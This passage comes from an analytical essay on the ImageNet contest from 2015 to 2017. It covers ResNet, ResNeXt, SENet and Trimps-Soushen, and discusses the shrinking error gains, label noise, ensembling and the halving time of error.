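ReCeption, the runner-up, missed 14 more of the 100,000 test images than Microsoft's winning entry. The results page lists six members, all from Google: Christian Szegedy, Drago Anguelov, Pierre Sermanet, Vincent Vanhoucke, Sergey Ioffe and Jianmin Chen. They described their system as the next generation of Inception and averaged four networks, compared with Microsoft's six. One of Microsoft's other entries had a higher error than ReCeption, at 3.69 percent.

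If Microsoft had not entered, Google's ReCeption would have won in 2015 with an error of 3.58 percent, and the curve would look the same. The 2015 step therefore depended on residual connections only if ReCeption used them too. The team's one-line description does not mention them, and Google submitted its entry before Microsoft published its paper. *Inception-v4, Inception-ResNet and the Impact of Residual Connections on Learning* (February 2016) presents adding them to Inception as new. ReCeption therefore probably did not use them, though this is an inference from later work.

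The 2016 paper also compared large Inception networks with and without residual connections. Similarly advanced networks of the two kinds recognised images about equally well, but those with residual connections trained much faster. The paper attributes the improvement over Google's earlier networks to the new networks' larger size.

This seems to conflict with Microsoft's experiments, in which shortcuts lowered the 34-layer network's top-1 error by 3.5 points. The rest of the architecture may explain the difference. Microsoft's plain network was a single chain of 34 layers, whereas an Inception module has several parallel branches, one of which He and colleagues described as a shortcut beside deeper ones. A signal can pass through that branch without crossing every layer, so Inception may already have avoided some of the problems that residual connections solved. Residual connections were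 therefore probably not the only way to reach an error of 3.6 percent in 2015.

ResNet's lead was much clearer in tasks that required locating objects. ImageNet ranked that year's teams by localisation error, which was 9.0 percent for Microsoft, 12.3 for Trimps-Soushen and 19.6 for Google's ReCeption. Much of that gap may reflect the methods for drawing boxes, since Google used a simple one. Microsoft's own tests on COCO, a collection of everyday scenes with many objects, avoid this problem because the team kept the same detection system and only replaced VGG's 16-layer network with a 101-layer ResNet. The main detection score, which runs from 0 to 100, rose from 21.2 to 27.2.

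## 2016 and 2017: Trimps-Soushen, SENet and the end of the contest

The winning error fell from 3.57 percent in 2015 to 2.99 percent in 2016 and 2.25 percent in 2017. These drops of 0.58 and 0.74 percentage points were much smaller than AlexNet's 9.4-point drop, but they were relative reductions of 16 and 25 percent. The 2016 winner, Trimps-Soushen, combined types of network that other researchers had already published. SENet, which won in 2017, added a small new component, the squeeze-and-excitation block, to existing designs.

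### Trimps-Soushen's combination of existing networks

Trimps-Soushen had come third in 2015. In its description on ImageNet's 2016 results page, the team lists four families of network: Inception, ResNet, Inception-ResNet and Wide ResNet. Inception-ResNet adds residual connections to Inception modules, and Wide ResNet uses more filters per layer and fewer layers than an ordinary ResNet. The team combined the networks' predictions, giving more weight to the more accurate networks. The team mentions no new architecture for classification.

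The team's error depended on how it combined its networks. Three of its entries had the winning error of 2.991 percent and differed only in their predicted boxes. A fourth, which merged the networks differently, had an error of 3.144 percent and would have finished third. The team had the same 2.991 percent error on the outside-data track with an entry that used extra annotations, which probably affected only the boxes.

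ResNeXt, a team from the University of California, San Diego and Facebook, came second with 3.031 percent. CU-DeepLink, from the Chinese University of Hong Kong and the company SenseTime, came third with 3.042 percent. First and second place were only 40 images in 100,000 apart, nearly a tie, as in 2015.

Most of the year's improvement also came well before the contest. In February 2016, Google's Inception-v4 paper reported an ensemble with an error of 3.08 percent, 0.49 points below the 2015 winning score. The 2016 winner improved on the 2015 score by 0.58 points. Both Trimps-Soushen and CU-DeepLink built on the Inception-ResNet design from the Inception-v4 paper.

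CU-DeepLink trained more than 20 networks, most of them with over 500 layers. The networks overfitted late in training, so the team used stochastic depth, which skips randomly chosen layers at each training step. Its best single network had an error of 4.27 percent on one crop per validation image. The full ensemble had an error below 2.8 percent on the validation images but 3.04 percent on the test images, a gap too large to be explained by chance. A Samsung team had 3.12 percent on the validation images and 3.17 percent on the test images. CU-DeepLink used a small neural network to merge its predictions and may have fitted it to the validation images, which would make the validation error too low.

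In 2016, ten of the 14 teams using only the contest's data beat Microsoft's winning score from 2015. The median of the teams' best error rates fell from 7.2 to 3.3 percent.

### ResNeXt's parallel paths

ResNeXt's four members included Kaiming He, who had moved from Microsoft to Facebook. Xie, Girshick and colleagues (2016), in *Aggregated Residual Transformations for Deep Neural Networks*, describe the design. They replaced the single chain of layers in each residual block with 32 parallel paths and added up the results:

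y = x + T₁(x) + T₂(x) + … + T₃₂(x)

Each path T condenses the 256 numbers at a position to 4, applies 3 × 3 filters to those, and expands them to 256 again. The weights are

32 × (256 × 4 + 9 × 4 × 4 + 4 × 256) = 70,144

This is almost the same as the 69,632 in ResNet's block, and the amount of computation is similar. Unlike the branches of an Inception module, the paths all have the same shape, so the designer chooses only how many there are and how wide to make them. AlexNet had split some layers in a similar way, but only to fit them onto two GPUs.

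With 50 layers, the parallel paths lowered the top-1 error on the validation images from 23.9 to 22.2 percent, and with 101 layers from 22.0 to 21.2. The 101-layer network's training error also fell, from 20 to 16 percent, so the gain did not come from less overfitting. Xie and colleagues then compared three networks that used twice as much computation as the 101-layer ResNet, whose top-5 error was 6.0 percent. A 200-layer ResNet lowered the error to 5.8 percent, a ResNet with wider layers to 5.7, and a ResNeXt with 64 paths to 5.3. With the parallel paths, however, a training step took 0.95 seconds instead of 0.70 for the same nominal computation, because the software handled the split layers inefficiently.

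In another of their experiments, removing the shortcuts raised the 50-layer ResNet's top-1 error by 7.3 percentage points but ResNeXt's by only 3.9. The smaller increase supports the idea that parallel branches helped Google's Inception networks nearly tie with ResNet in 2015.

A single ResNeXt, run on whole photographs at several sizes, had a top-5 error of 3.7 percent. The ensemble had an error of 3.03 percent after a final adjustment using the validation images. Without that adjustment, its error was 3.12 percent, and it would have finished behind CU-DeepLink.

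### The squeeze-and-excitation block

WMW, the 2017 winner, consisted of Jie Hu and Gang Sun of Momenta, a Chinese self-driving company, and Li Shen of Oxford. *Squeeze-and-Excitation Networks* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2017) addresses a limitation of convolutional layers, in which a filter's response at one position does not depend on what is elsewhere in the photograph. The paper's new block uses a summary of the whole image to strengthen or weaken each filter's responses.

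The grid of responses from one filter is called a channel. Take a layer with 256 channels, each a grid of 56 × 56 numbers. The block has three steps:

1. Squeeze: average all the numbers in each channel. This leaves 256 averages, z.
2. Excitation: pass the averages through two small fully connected layers. The first condenses them to 16 numbers and sets negative ones to zero. The second expands them to 256 again, and a sigmoid function turns each into a value between 0 and 1.
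3. Scale: multiply every number in a channel by that channel's value.

Written out, with W₁ and W₂ as the weights of the two small layers, the last two steps are

s = sigmoid(W₂ × max(0, W₁ × z))

new channel c = s_c × old channel c

where sigmoid(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t)). If a channel contains the responses 1, 3, 0 and 4 and its value s_c is 0.9, the block passes on 0.9, 2.7, 0 and 3.6. If s_c is 0.1, it passes on 0.1, 0.3, 0 and 0.4, and the channel has little effect on later layers. The values depend on the photograph, whereas the filters stay the same for every photograph once training ends. Because the block computes each value separately, it can emphasise many channels at once.

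In a ResNet, the squeeze-and-excitation block rescales the output of the residual layers before the shortcut adds the input back. In an Inception network, it rescales the output of a whole module.

Replacing the sigmoid with a rectifier raised a 50-layer network's top-5 error from 6.03 to 6.98 percent, which was worse than the 6.55 percent it had with no blocks at all. Other choices had little effect. Taking each channel's maximum instead of its average gave 6.09 percent, and condensing the averages by a factor of 2, 4 or 8 instead of 16 changed the error by less than 0.1 percentage points.

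### Extra cost and single-network gains

Adding the blocks to a 50-layer ResNet raises the computation per crop from 3.86 to 3.87 billion multiplications, or by 0.26 percent. The number of weights rises by about 10 percent, from 25 million to 27.5 million. Most of the new weights are in the last few blocks, where there are 2,048 channels, and leaving those blocks out cuts the increase to 4 percent while adding less than 0.1 percentage points to the error. A training step on eight GPUs took 209 milliseconds instead of 190, a 10 percent increase that is much larger than the increase in multiplications.

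Hu, Shen and colleagues trained eight kinds of network with and without the blocks, using the same settings each time. The errors are for single networks, each tested on one crop per validation image.

| Network | Top-5 error without blocks (%) | With blocks (%) | Relative reduction (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG, 16 layers | 8.81 | 7.70 | 13 |
| Batch-normalised Inception | 7.89 | 7.14 | 10 |
| ResNet, 50 layers | 7.48 | 6.62 | 11 |
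| ResNet, 101 layers | 6.52 | 6.07 | 7 |
| ResNet, 152 layers | 6.34 | 5.73 | 10 |
| ResNeXt, 50 layers | 5.90 | 5.49 | 7 |
| ResNeXt, 101 layers | 5.57 | 5.01 | 10 |
| Inception-ResNet | 5.21 | 4.79 | 8 |

The blocks helped every network. With them, the 50-layer ResNet almost matched the plain 101-layer one using half the computation.

The team later trained the 50-layer networks about three times as long, with slightly softened labels, and the advantage of the blocks fell from 0.86 to 0.52 percentage points. The new training alone cut the plain network's error from 7.48 to 6.55 percent, a larger improvement than the blocks had originally brought.

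### The 2017 result

WMW scored 2.251 percent with an ensemble of SENets, the team's name for networks with the new blocks, run on several crops and image sizes. The team's most accurate single network, SENet-154, added the blocks to a modified ResNeXt. On one crop per validation image, it had an error of 4.47 percent at the usual 224 × 224 pixels and 3.79 percent at 320 × 320. The best ResNeXt without the blocks had errors of 5.3 and 4.4 percent on similar tests.

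SENet's blocks cannot explain the whole 25 percent fall in the winning error, because they lowered the error of single networks by only 7 to 13 percent. If they help ensembles about as much, they account for at most about half of the fall. The rest probably came from stronger base networks and better training. In their workshop slides, Hu, Shen and Sun also list rotated and recoloured training images and a sampling method that balances the categories.

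| Team | Top-5 error, provided data (%) | Main approach to classification |
|---|---|---|
| WMW | 2.251 | Squeeze-and-excitation blocks |
| Trimps-Soushen | 2.481 | Several measures against overfitting |
| NUS-Qihoo | 2.740 | Networks with residual and densely connected paths |
| BDAT | 2.962 | ResNet and Inception networks with attention |

All four teams beat the 2016 winning score. Trimps-Soushen improved on its own 2016 result by 0.51 points, which is more than two-thirds of the fall in the winning error. Its description on ImageNet's 2017 results page mentions stochastic depth, more varied training images and the removal of redundant layers, but not squeeze-and-excitation blocks. WMW's lead was still statistically significant, unlike those of the previous two winners. It missed 230 fewer images than Trimps-Soushen, a gap of more than three standard errors even if the two systems shared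 no mistakes.

WMW won only on classification error and submitted no bounding boxes. NUS-Qihoo, a team from Singapore and the Chinese company Qihoo 360, won the official localisation task with an error of 6.2 percent.

Further down the field there was little progress. The median of the teams' best errors was 3.2 percent, against 3.3 the year before.

### The end of the contest

Participation peaked in 2016. Park and colleagues count 157 entries in 2015, 172 in 2016 and 115 in 2017, across all tasks. In classification and localisation, entries fell from 55 to 42 and teams from 14 to 11.

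ImageNet (2017) announced that the workshop on 26 July would mark the last of the competitions and would focus on unanswered questions and future directions. That day, ImageNet handed the contest's three tasks (locating objects, detecting every object in an image, and detecting objects in video) to Kaggle, a website that hosts data science competitions. The organisers explained why they chose Kaggle but not why they were ending their own contest. In *Where have we been?*, the slides for the workshop's opening talk, Li and Deng (2017) pointed to Kaggle's community of more than a million data scientists and wrote that "democratizing data is vital to democratizing AI". The ImageNet website stayed online at Stanford.

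The low classification error may well have contributed to the organisers' decision to stop, and Li and Deng did celebrate a tenfold reduction. But it cannot be the whole reason, because the detection task ended too, and the best system's average precision there was only 0.73 out of a possible 1, up from 0.66 in 2016.

In the talk, Li and Deng proposed moving next from naming objects to understanding scenes. One of their examples is a photograph of a man weighing himself while someone behind him presses a foot on the scale. A system that recognises the people and the scale still misses the prank. They presented Visual Genome as a step towards understanding scenes. It contains about 108,000 images, with descriptions of objects and their relationships and 1.8 million questions and answers. Their longer-term aim was to combine vision and language with understanding and action.

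Researchers kept lowering the error on the 1,000 categories after the contest ended. A later version of the SENet paper lists a very large ResNeXt that first trained on about a billion loosely labelled images. Its top-5 validation error on a single crop was 2.4 percent, close to the score of WMW's ensemble. The best result without extra images was 3.5 percent. In the 2017 contest, outside data had lowered NUS-Qihoo's error by only 0.03 percentage points. Much larger quantities of extra images could evidently still help, although part of the gain may have come from the size of the network, whose 32 paths were each 12 times as wide as those in the original ResNeXt.

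## What drove the error down and why the gains shrank

The winning error fell from 16.4 to 2.25 percent as teams changed their networks, the amount of computation they used and the number of predictions they averaged. More pictures did not cause the drop, since every contest from 2012 on supplied the same 1.2 million labelled photographs for classification. The table gives the layers, weights and computation of a single network, the largest one where a team used several.

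| Winner | Layers | Weights (millions) | Multiplications per crop (billions) | Training computation (AlexNet = 1) | Networks averaged | Crops per network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, 2012 | 8 | 61 | 0.7 | 1 | 5 | 10 |
| Clarifai, 2013 | no figure | 65 | no figure | no figure | several | no figure |
| GoogLeNet, 2014 | 22 | 7 | 1.5 | no figure | 7 | 144 |
| ResNet, 2015 | 152 | 60 | 11.3 | 23 | 6 | whole images, several sizes |
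| Trimps-Soushen, 2016 | no figure | no figure | no figure | no figure | several | no figure |
| SENet, 2017 | 154 | 115 | 21 | no figure | several | several crops and sizes |

Training the 152-layer ResNet took an estimated 23 times as much computation as training AlexNet. ResNet processed about 154 million photographs, counting repeats (600,000 updates on 256 photographs each), compared with about 108 million for AlexNet, and it needed 16 times as many multiplications per photograph.

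The number of weights explains very little of the fall in error, since GoogLeNet had about a ninth as many as Clarifai's network and a much lower error. Depth explains more of it, but only until 2015. In their conference slides on ResNet, He and colleagues plotted depth beside the error under the heading "Revolution of Depth", from shallow systems through networks of 8, 19 and 22 layers to one of 152. After that, the winning error fell by another 37 percent, although SENet's largest network had only two more layers than the deepest ResNet, and CU-DeepLink's networks of more than 500 layers only came third in 2016.

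Teams also used far more computation on each test photograph. AlexNet's entry ran 5 networks on 10 crops of each photograph, at 0.7 billion multiplications per run, for a total of 35 billion. GoogLeNet's entry ran 7 networks on 144 crops, at 1.5 billion per run, for a total of about 1.5 trillion. The total grew 43-fold, although each run needed only about twice as many multiplications.

### What averaging contributed

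A single network's error can be compared with an ensemble's only if both were measured on the same images. For ResNet, the single network's 4.49 percent is a validation score and the ensemble's 3.57 percent is a test score, so they can't be compared. (*Inception-v4, Inception-ResNet and the Impact of Residual Connections on Learning* lists the ensemble among validation results at 3.6 percent, but that is the test score, rounded.) SENet's 3.79 and 2.25 percent have the same problem. Trimps-Soushen entered only ensembles in 2016, so it has no single-network entry to compare.

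Both kinds of score are available for some other systems. The PReLU paper by He and colleagues gives VGG's two test scores, and ImageNet's 2016 results page gives both for a Samsung team, a team from KAIST and Hanwha Techwin, and a team called NEU_SMILELAB.

| System | Images | One network (%) | Ensemble (%) | Relative reduction (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, 2012 | validation | 18.2 | 16.4 | 10 |
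| Clarifai, 2013 | test | 12.5 | 11.7 | 6 |
| GoogLeNet, 2014 | validation | 7.89 | 6.67 | 15 |
| VGG, 2014 | test | 8.43 | 7.32 | 13 |
| Inception-v3, 2015 | validation | 4.3 | 3.6 | 16 |
| Inception-v4 and Inception-ResNet, 2016 | validation | 3.7 | 3.1 | 16 |
| Samsung, 2016 | test | 3.61 | 3.17 | 12 |
| KAIST and Hanwha Techwin, 2016 | test | 3.65 | 3.42 | 6 |
| NEU_SMILELAB, 2016 | test | 4.51 | 3.98 | 12 |

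Averaging several networks cut the error by 6 to 16 percent, and the size of this reduction showed only a weak upward trend over time. Averaging therefore lowered every point on the curve but changed its slope little. From AlexNet to Google's networks of early 2016, the single-network error on the validation images fell by a factor of 4.9 and the ensemble error by a factor of 5.3.

However, the single networks in this table already averaged their predictions over many crops of each image, and the number of crops grew. Google's Inception-ResNet-v2 had an error of 4.9 percent with one crop, 4.1 percent with 12 and 3.7 percent with 144. The one-crop figure is about 0.15 points too low because it leaves out about 1,700 awkward validation images, so the corrected figure is roughly 5.05 percent. AlexNet, run once per image, would have had an error of about 19.5 percent. By this measure, the networks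 improved by a factor of 3.9, and more averaging at test time accounts for the remaining factor of about 1.4.

Averaging may also have hidden some of the later progress. *PolyNet* (2017) reports a network whose top-5 error was 13 percent lower than Inception-ResNet-v2's with one crop (4.25 percent against 4.9), but only 7 percent lower with many crops (3.45 against 3.7). Google's researchers were also surprised that their single-crop gains did not carry over fully to ensembles, though their own top-5 figures show little sign of this. From Inception-v3 to the best 2016 networks, the single-crop error fell from 5.6 to 4.9 percent and the ensemble error from 3.6 to 3.1, about the same proportion.

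### Better methods or more computation

*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, a 2020 paper by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI, compared how much computation successive designs needed in training to reach AlexNet's level, set at 79.1 percent top-5 accuracy. EfficientNet-b0, from 2019, needed 1/44 as many operations as AlexNet, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months. Holding the target fixed isolates the effect of better methods. But the target is an error of 20.9 percent, and a method that saves computation at that level may not save as much at 3 percent.

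Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu covered a wider range two years later in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*. They fitted a statistical model to published ImageNet results, in which performance depends on computation, data and the state of algorithms. They then divided the improvement among these factors using Shapley values, which average each factor's contribution over every order in which the factors could be added. By this measure, better algorithms and more computation contributed about equally. They estimated that new algorithms halved the computation needed for a given performance every nine months, with a 95 percent interval of 4 to 25 months.

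That interval is very wide. Over the 57 months between AlexNet's win and SENet's, halving every nine months would give an 80-fold saving, while halving every 25 months would give a fivefold saving and halving every four months a saving of nearly 20,000-fold. The interval also includes Hernandez and Brown's figure of 16 months.

ResNet's figures allow a rough check on the winners themselves. From the 34-layer version to the 152-layer one, computation per crop rose 3.1-fold and the ten-crop error fell from 7.46 to 5.71 percent. If the error falls as a fixed power of computation, this gives

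error ∝ computation^(−0.23)

The 152-layer ResNet used 16 times as much computation as AlexNet. By this rule, that increase would have lowered the error from AlexNet's 18.2 percent to about 9.5 percent, and the remaining drop to 5.71 percent would have had to come from better design and training. Computation would then account for a little over half of the proportional fall. Using the 50-layer network as the starting point instead of the 34-layer one gives a power of −0.15 and reduces computation's share to just over a third.

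These shares agree with Erdil and Besiroglu's roughly equal split between new methods and added computation, but the division is somewhat artificial because much of the new methods' contribution was to make added computation useful. Before shortcut connections, adding layers to a plain 18-layer network increased both its computation and its error.

### Why the later gains look small

The gains shrank after 2015 partly because there was less error left to remove. Repeating 2015's 46 percent relative reduction in 2016 would have lowered the error by only 1.7 points. Teams also had about six months less time than the year before. But the error fell by just 0.58 points in 2016, so these two factors leave much of the slowdown unexplained.

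*ConvNets and ImageNet Beyond Accuracy* (2017) attributes the "marked slowdown" in progress to ImageNet being "(almost) solved" as far as accuracy is concerned. The explanation, which many people find natural, is that a system that has learned everything it can will still lose points on photographs with faulty labels. Better recognition cannot recover those points, so the error approaches a floor above zero.

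ImageNet's labels have faults, though most of the evidence concerns top-1 error. In *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020), Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues had annotators identify the objects in 10,000 validation images. More than a fifth of the images (2,156) contained objects from at least two of the contest's categories. Top-1 accuracy was roughly 10 percent lower on these images, but the gap almost vanished when the researchers counted the label of any object present as correct. For *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, three people relabelled 40,000 images, and about 20 percent had more than one valid label.

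Allowing five guesses mostly solves the problem of photographs that show several objects but have only one label, as the organisers intended. One photograph in Tsipras and colleagues' study is labelled "wall clock" but also shows a studio couch, a pillow, a table lamp and a lampshade, and five guesses are just enough to name them all. However, the researchers point out that the top-5 measure makes systems look better than they are on photographs of a single object, where they can make four wrong guesses without penalty.

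Overlapping categories work the same way. Tsipras and colleagues found pairs, such as "rifle" and "assault rifle", that none of their networks could separate much better than chance. The cause is probably how ImageNet collected its labels. Annotators saw one proposed label at a time without knowing the other categories, so a picture of an assault rifle found in a search for rifles could easily keep the label "rifle". When Tsipras and colleagues repeated this procedure, annotators accepted some other label at least as often as the official one for nearly 40 percent of the images. Even a perfect system's first guess would be wrong for about half the images in an inseparable pair, but its five guesses could include both labels.

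### The errors that five guesses cannot fix

A lower limit on top-5 error has to come from other cases, such as wrong labels or photographs with so many objects that five guesses cannot cover them. In *Why Do Deep Neural Networks Still Not Recognize These Images?*, Lee, Agarwal and Kim (2017) built an ensemble of five networks with an error of 3.29 percent, close to the winning level. They drew 400 of its failures at random from the validation images and had an observer sort them by cause. The last column below divides the 3.29 percent among the causes in the same proportions.

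| Cause | Failures | Share (%) | Percentage points of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong prediction | 130 | 32.5 | 1.07 |
| Labelled object not prominent | 87 | 21.8 | 0.72 |
| Wrong label | 79 | 19.8 | 0.65 |
| Label and prediction mean nearly the same | 61 | 15.2 | 0.50 |
| Hard even for people | 43 | 10.8 | 0.35 |

Some images had wrong labels, such as a flute labelled as an oboe and a spider labelled as a tick. Wrong labels added about 0.65 points to this system's error rate, twice the organisers' estimate of 0.3 percent, but that estimate was based on so few cases that the two figures don't really conflict.

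Adding the cases where the labelled object was not prominent and those where two labels meant nearly the same thing brings the total to 1.87 points. This total is not a firm lower limit on the error rate, though SENet's 2.25 percent came within 0.4 points of it. Only the errors from wrong labels come close to being unavoidable, and even then a system may happen to include the wrong label among its five guesses if the two objects look alike, as flutes and oboes do. A system can also name an object in the background. The sorting itself depended on one observer, who had to decide what counted as prominent.

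The clear mistakes also left room for improvement. Most of them involved photographs with odd lighting or motion blur, and Lee and colleagues suggested training on distorted images to reduce them. In 2014, Russakovsky and colleagues had predicted that errors caused by filters, rotations and collages would be relatively easy to eliminate, while abstract depictions of objects might be harder.

*ConvNets and ImageNet Beyond Accuracy* reaches its "almost solved" conclusion by a different method. Crowd workers looked at photographs that a network had got wrong, along with the network's five guesses, and judged whether any guess was acceptable. After this correction, the top-5 error was 1.94 percent when the workers saw every photograph with a wrong first guess, and 1.37 percent when they saw only those where all five guesses were wrong.

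These numbers measure how many answers people will accept, not the lowest achievable error, and crowd workers tend to accept wrong labels for terriers. The networks ran on one central crop, a test on which a 101-layer ResNet normally has an error of about 6.5 percent. If the network in this experiment was similar, the workers accepted answers that made up about five points of its error. SENet's ensemble later had an error of 2.25 percent against the original type of labels, so most of the mistakes the workers accepted were avoidable.

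### Lower errors after the contest

In 2021 Hieu Pham and colleagues at Google reported a top-5 error of 1.2 percent on the validation images in *Meta Pseudo Labels*, using one large network that had also learned from a huge collection of unlabelled pictures. A validation score isn't strictly comparable with SENet's test score, but the two sets have usually agreed to within about 0.1 points. So neither 2.25 percent nor 1.87 percent was the floor, and at least 1 of SENet's 2.25 points could be removed without changing the original labels.

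Later networks may have learned ImageNet's quirks instead of getting better at recognising things, and there is some evidence for this. For nearly a third of the photographs with several objects, Tsipras and colleagues' annotators chose a different main object from the one in the label, yet networks still predicted the label far more often than chance. The networks must have picked up patterns in the dataset that people don't notice.

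The mistakes also became milder. Peychev, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet*, sorted the top-1 errors of more than 900 networks and found that severe errors made up a much smaller share in the more accurate ones. Even the best networks still make some obvious errors. *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022) describes a manual review of every remaining mistake that a few top models made on a set of images with several accepted labels each. Nearly half turned out not to be mistakes, but the reviewers also collected 68 images on which the models made obvious errors.

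A floor would also have affected the size of each year's gain in a predictable way. If f is the part of the error that no system can remove, the real relative reduction from one year to the next is

(old error − new error) / (old error − f)

The table applies this to the last three steps for four values of f: zero, the organisers' estimate of wrong labels, the 2021 validation error, and the total of Lee and colleagues' three doubtful categories.

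| Assumed floor (%) | 2014 to 2015 (%) | 2015 to 2016 (%) | 2016 to 2017 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 46 | 16 | 25 |
| 0.3 | 49 | 18 | 27 |
| 1.2 | 57 | 24 | 41 |
| 1.87 | 65 | 34 | 66 |

If flaws in the labels put a high floor under the error rate, the 2017 gain could be as impressive as ResNet's in 2015, but the 2016 gain could not. For the 2016 winner to have removed as large a share of the error above the floor as ResNet did, the floor would have to be 2.86 percent, and SENet went well below that in 2017. The labels were therefore not the main reason the 2016 gain was small.

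### Ideas and effort

The timing suggests that the gains shrank for lack of new ideas. The 2015 winner could draw on better starting weights, batch normalisation and residual connections, all new since the previous contest. Google's ensemble of February 2016 then supplied most of that year's gain, and the winning team in September, which combined existing designs, cut its error by only 3 percent. Error started falling faster again in 2017. A lower limit on error would not explain that, but a field that had used up one set of ideas and not yet found the next would. Making networks larger helped little by then, since ResNets with twice the computation of the 101-layer version improved on it by only 0.2 to 0.3 points.

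Reduced effort is harder to rule out as a cause of the shrinking gains, although the entry counts from Park and colleagues contradict it. Entries across all tasks rose almost sixfold from 2012 to their peak in 2016, the year with the smallest relative gain since AlexNet. In 2017, entries fell by a third, but the relative gain was larger.

But the number of entries doesn't show who was competing. Google and Microsoft had practically tied for first place in 2015, and neither company's name appears among the 2016 classification teams, although Google's February ensemble would have come fourth. Hardware limited some of the teams that did enter. Samsung's team told ImageNet that it had trained only three networks because it lacked time and GPUs, yet it finished within 0.2 points of the winner. If Google or Microsoft had put its resources behind an entry, the winning error in 2016 might well have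 been lower.

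## Whether the descent was smooth

The winning error fell in every contest, but not at a steady pace. The biggest improvement came in 2012 if measured in percentage points, in 2015 if measured as a relative reduction, and in 2014 after allowing for the uneven gaps between contests.

### Four ways to measure a step

The table uses each year's best provided-data score. The last column shows the number of photographs per mistake, which is 1 divided by the error rate. This number rose from 3.5 in 2010 to 44 in 2017.

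| Step | Fall (points) | Relative reduction (%) | Fall in log-odds | Rise in photographs per mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 to 2011 | 2.4 | 8.5 | 0.12 | 0.3 |
| 2011 to 2012 | 9.4 | 36.3 | 0.57 | 2.2 |
| 2012 to 2013 | 4.7 | 28.5 | 0.39 | 2.4 |
| 2013 to 2014 | 5.1 | 43.3 | 0.62 | 6.5 |
| 2014 to 2015 | 3.1 | 46.4 | 0.66 | 13.0 |
| 2015 to 2016 | 0.6 | 16.1 | 0.18 | 5.4 |
| 2016 to 2017 | 0.7 | 24.7 | 0.29 | 11.0 |

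AlexNet cut the error by 9.4 percentage points, nearly twice as much as any other step. No team could have matched that from 2015 on, because GoogLeNet had already brought the error down to 6.66 percent in 2014. Percentage points are therefore a poor measure of whether progress slowed.

Relative changes avoid this problem, but they depend on whether one counts mistakes or correct answers. ResNet cut the error rate by 46 percent in 2015, more than AlexNet's 36 percent in 2012. But AlexNet raised the share of correct answers by 13 percent, from 74.2 to 83.6 percent, while ResNet raised it by only 3 percent, from 93.3 to 96.4 percent.

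Log-odds treat both counts alike. For an error rate p, they are

log-odds = ln( p / (1 − p) )

The top-5 error rate was 0.258 in 2011, so the log-odds of an error were ln(0.258/0.742), or −1.06. In 2012 they fell by 0.57 to ln(0.164/0.836), or −1.63. The falls in 2014 and 2015 were similar, at 0.62 and 0.66. Using accuracy instead of error would change only the sign of these values.

The choice of scale matters most near zero. Going from 50 to 49 percent error and going from 2 to 1 percent are both falls of one point, but the first removes one mistake in fifty and the second removes half of them. In log-odds, the first is a fall of 0.04 and the second a fall of 0.70. Rounding also matters more near zero. Park and colleagues marked the last two falls on their chart as 16.7 and 23.3 percent, which match the rounded scores of 3.6, 3.0 and 2.3 percent. The unrounded scores give 16.1 and 24.7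 percent, so rounding made the recovery in 2017 look smaller than it was.

The right scale depends on the purpose. Someone who has to fix a system's mistakes by hand cares about how many there are, so the relative reduction or the number of photographs per mistake is more useful. Measured in photographs per mistake, the 2017 improvement was the second-largest and the 2012 improvement the second-smallest. On all four scales, however, the 2016 improvement was smaller than those of 2015 and 2017.

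### Correcting for the gaps between contests

ImageNet (2010) released the first full results on 3 September 2010, and ImageNet's *beyond ilsvrc* (2017) dates the last to 17 July 2017. Successive results came 277 to 479 days apart, so a fair comparison of the drops in error has to use rates.

One such rate is the halving time, the number of months the error would need to fall by half if it kept falling at the same relative pace:

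halving time = months elapsed × ln 2 / ln(old error / new error)

| Step | Days between results | Points per year | Log-odds per year | Halving time (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 to 2011 | 418 | 2.1 | 0.11 | 107 |
| 2011 to 2012 | 353 | 9.7 | 0.59 | 18 |
| 2012 to 2013 | 397 | 4.3 | 0.36 | 27 |
| 2013 to 2014 | 277 | 6.7 | 0.82 | 11 |
| 2014 to 2015 | 479 | 2.4 | 0.50 | 17 |
| 2015 to 2016 | 291 | 0.7 | 0.23 | 38 |
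| 2016 to 2017 | 294 | 0.9 | 0.36 | 24 |

In relative terms, error fell fastest from Clarifai to GoogLeNet. ResNet's 2015 step looked bigger mainly because the teams had 16 months instead of nine. AlexNet's and ResNet's steps had almost the same halving time, 17.8 and 17.5 months, but AlexNet's was the fastest of all in percentage points per year.

The date of the 2013 results is doubtful, because ImageNet (2013) lists them under 14 November, a day before its submission deadline and eight days before an extended one. If the final scores came out only at the workshop on 7 December, the step from 2012 to 2013 would be slightly slower and the halving time for the step from 2013 to 2014 would be 10 months instead of 11, but the ranking of the steps would not change.

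Over longer periods the halving times are less erratic. From October 2012 to December 2015, the error fell from 16.42 to 3.57 percent in 37.9 months:

37.9 × 0.693 / ln(16.42 / 3.57) = 17.2 months

From then until July 2017, the error's halving time was 28.9 months. The halving time was 19.9 months from AlexNet to SENet and 22.6 months from the first contest to the last.

The apparent sharp slowdown after ResNet, from 17 to 29 months, depends on where one splits the series. Splitting it one contest earlier gives 17.0 months for 2012 to 2014 and 22.3 months for 2014 to 2017, which is a much milder slowdown. With only five steps after AlexNet, one slow year can change these figures considerably, and the slow progress in 2016 had more to do with ideas and entrants than with faulty labels.

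### Progress between the contests

Because the contest was held once a year, the curve shows any progress between two sets of results as a single step. From 2014 on, published results fill in some of the gaps, since the test server also scored systems between contests. ImageNet opened the 2014 server on the day it announced that year's winners, and the 2015 server seven weeks after that year's results.

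| Date | System | Top-5 error (%) | Relative reduction since the row above (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2014 | GoogLeNet | 6.66 | |
| February 2015 | Google's batch-normalised networks | 4.82 | 28 |
| December 2015 | ResNet | 3.57 | 26 |
| February 2016 | Google's Inception-v4 ensemble | 3.08 | 14 |
| September 2016 | Trimps-Soushen | 2.99 | 3 |
| July 2017 | SENet | 2.25 | 25 |

The largest relative reduction in the contest series, the 46 percent of 2015, turns out to be two reductions of about equal size. The first took roughly six months and the second ten. (The table leaves out Baidu's rule-breaking scores.)

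Progress in 2016 looks less smooth in the more detailed record than in the annual contest results, which average a fast period and a slow one into a single slow decline. Until Google's February result, the error was falling fast enough to halve in about a year. From then until September, it fell so slowly that halving it would have taken about 14 years.

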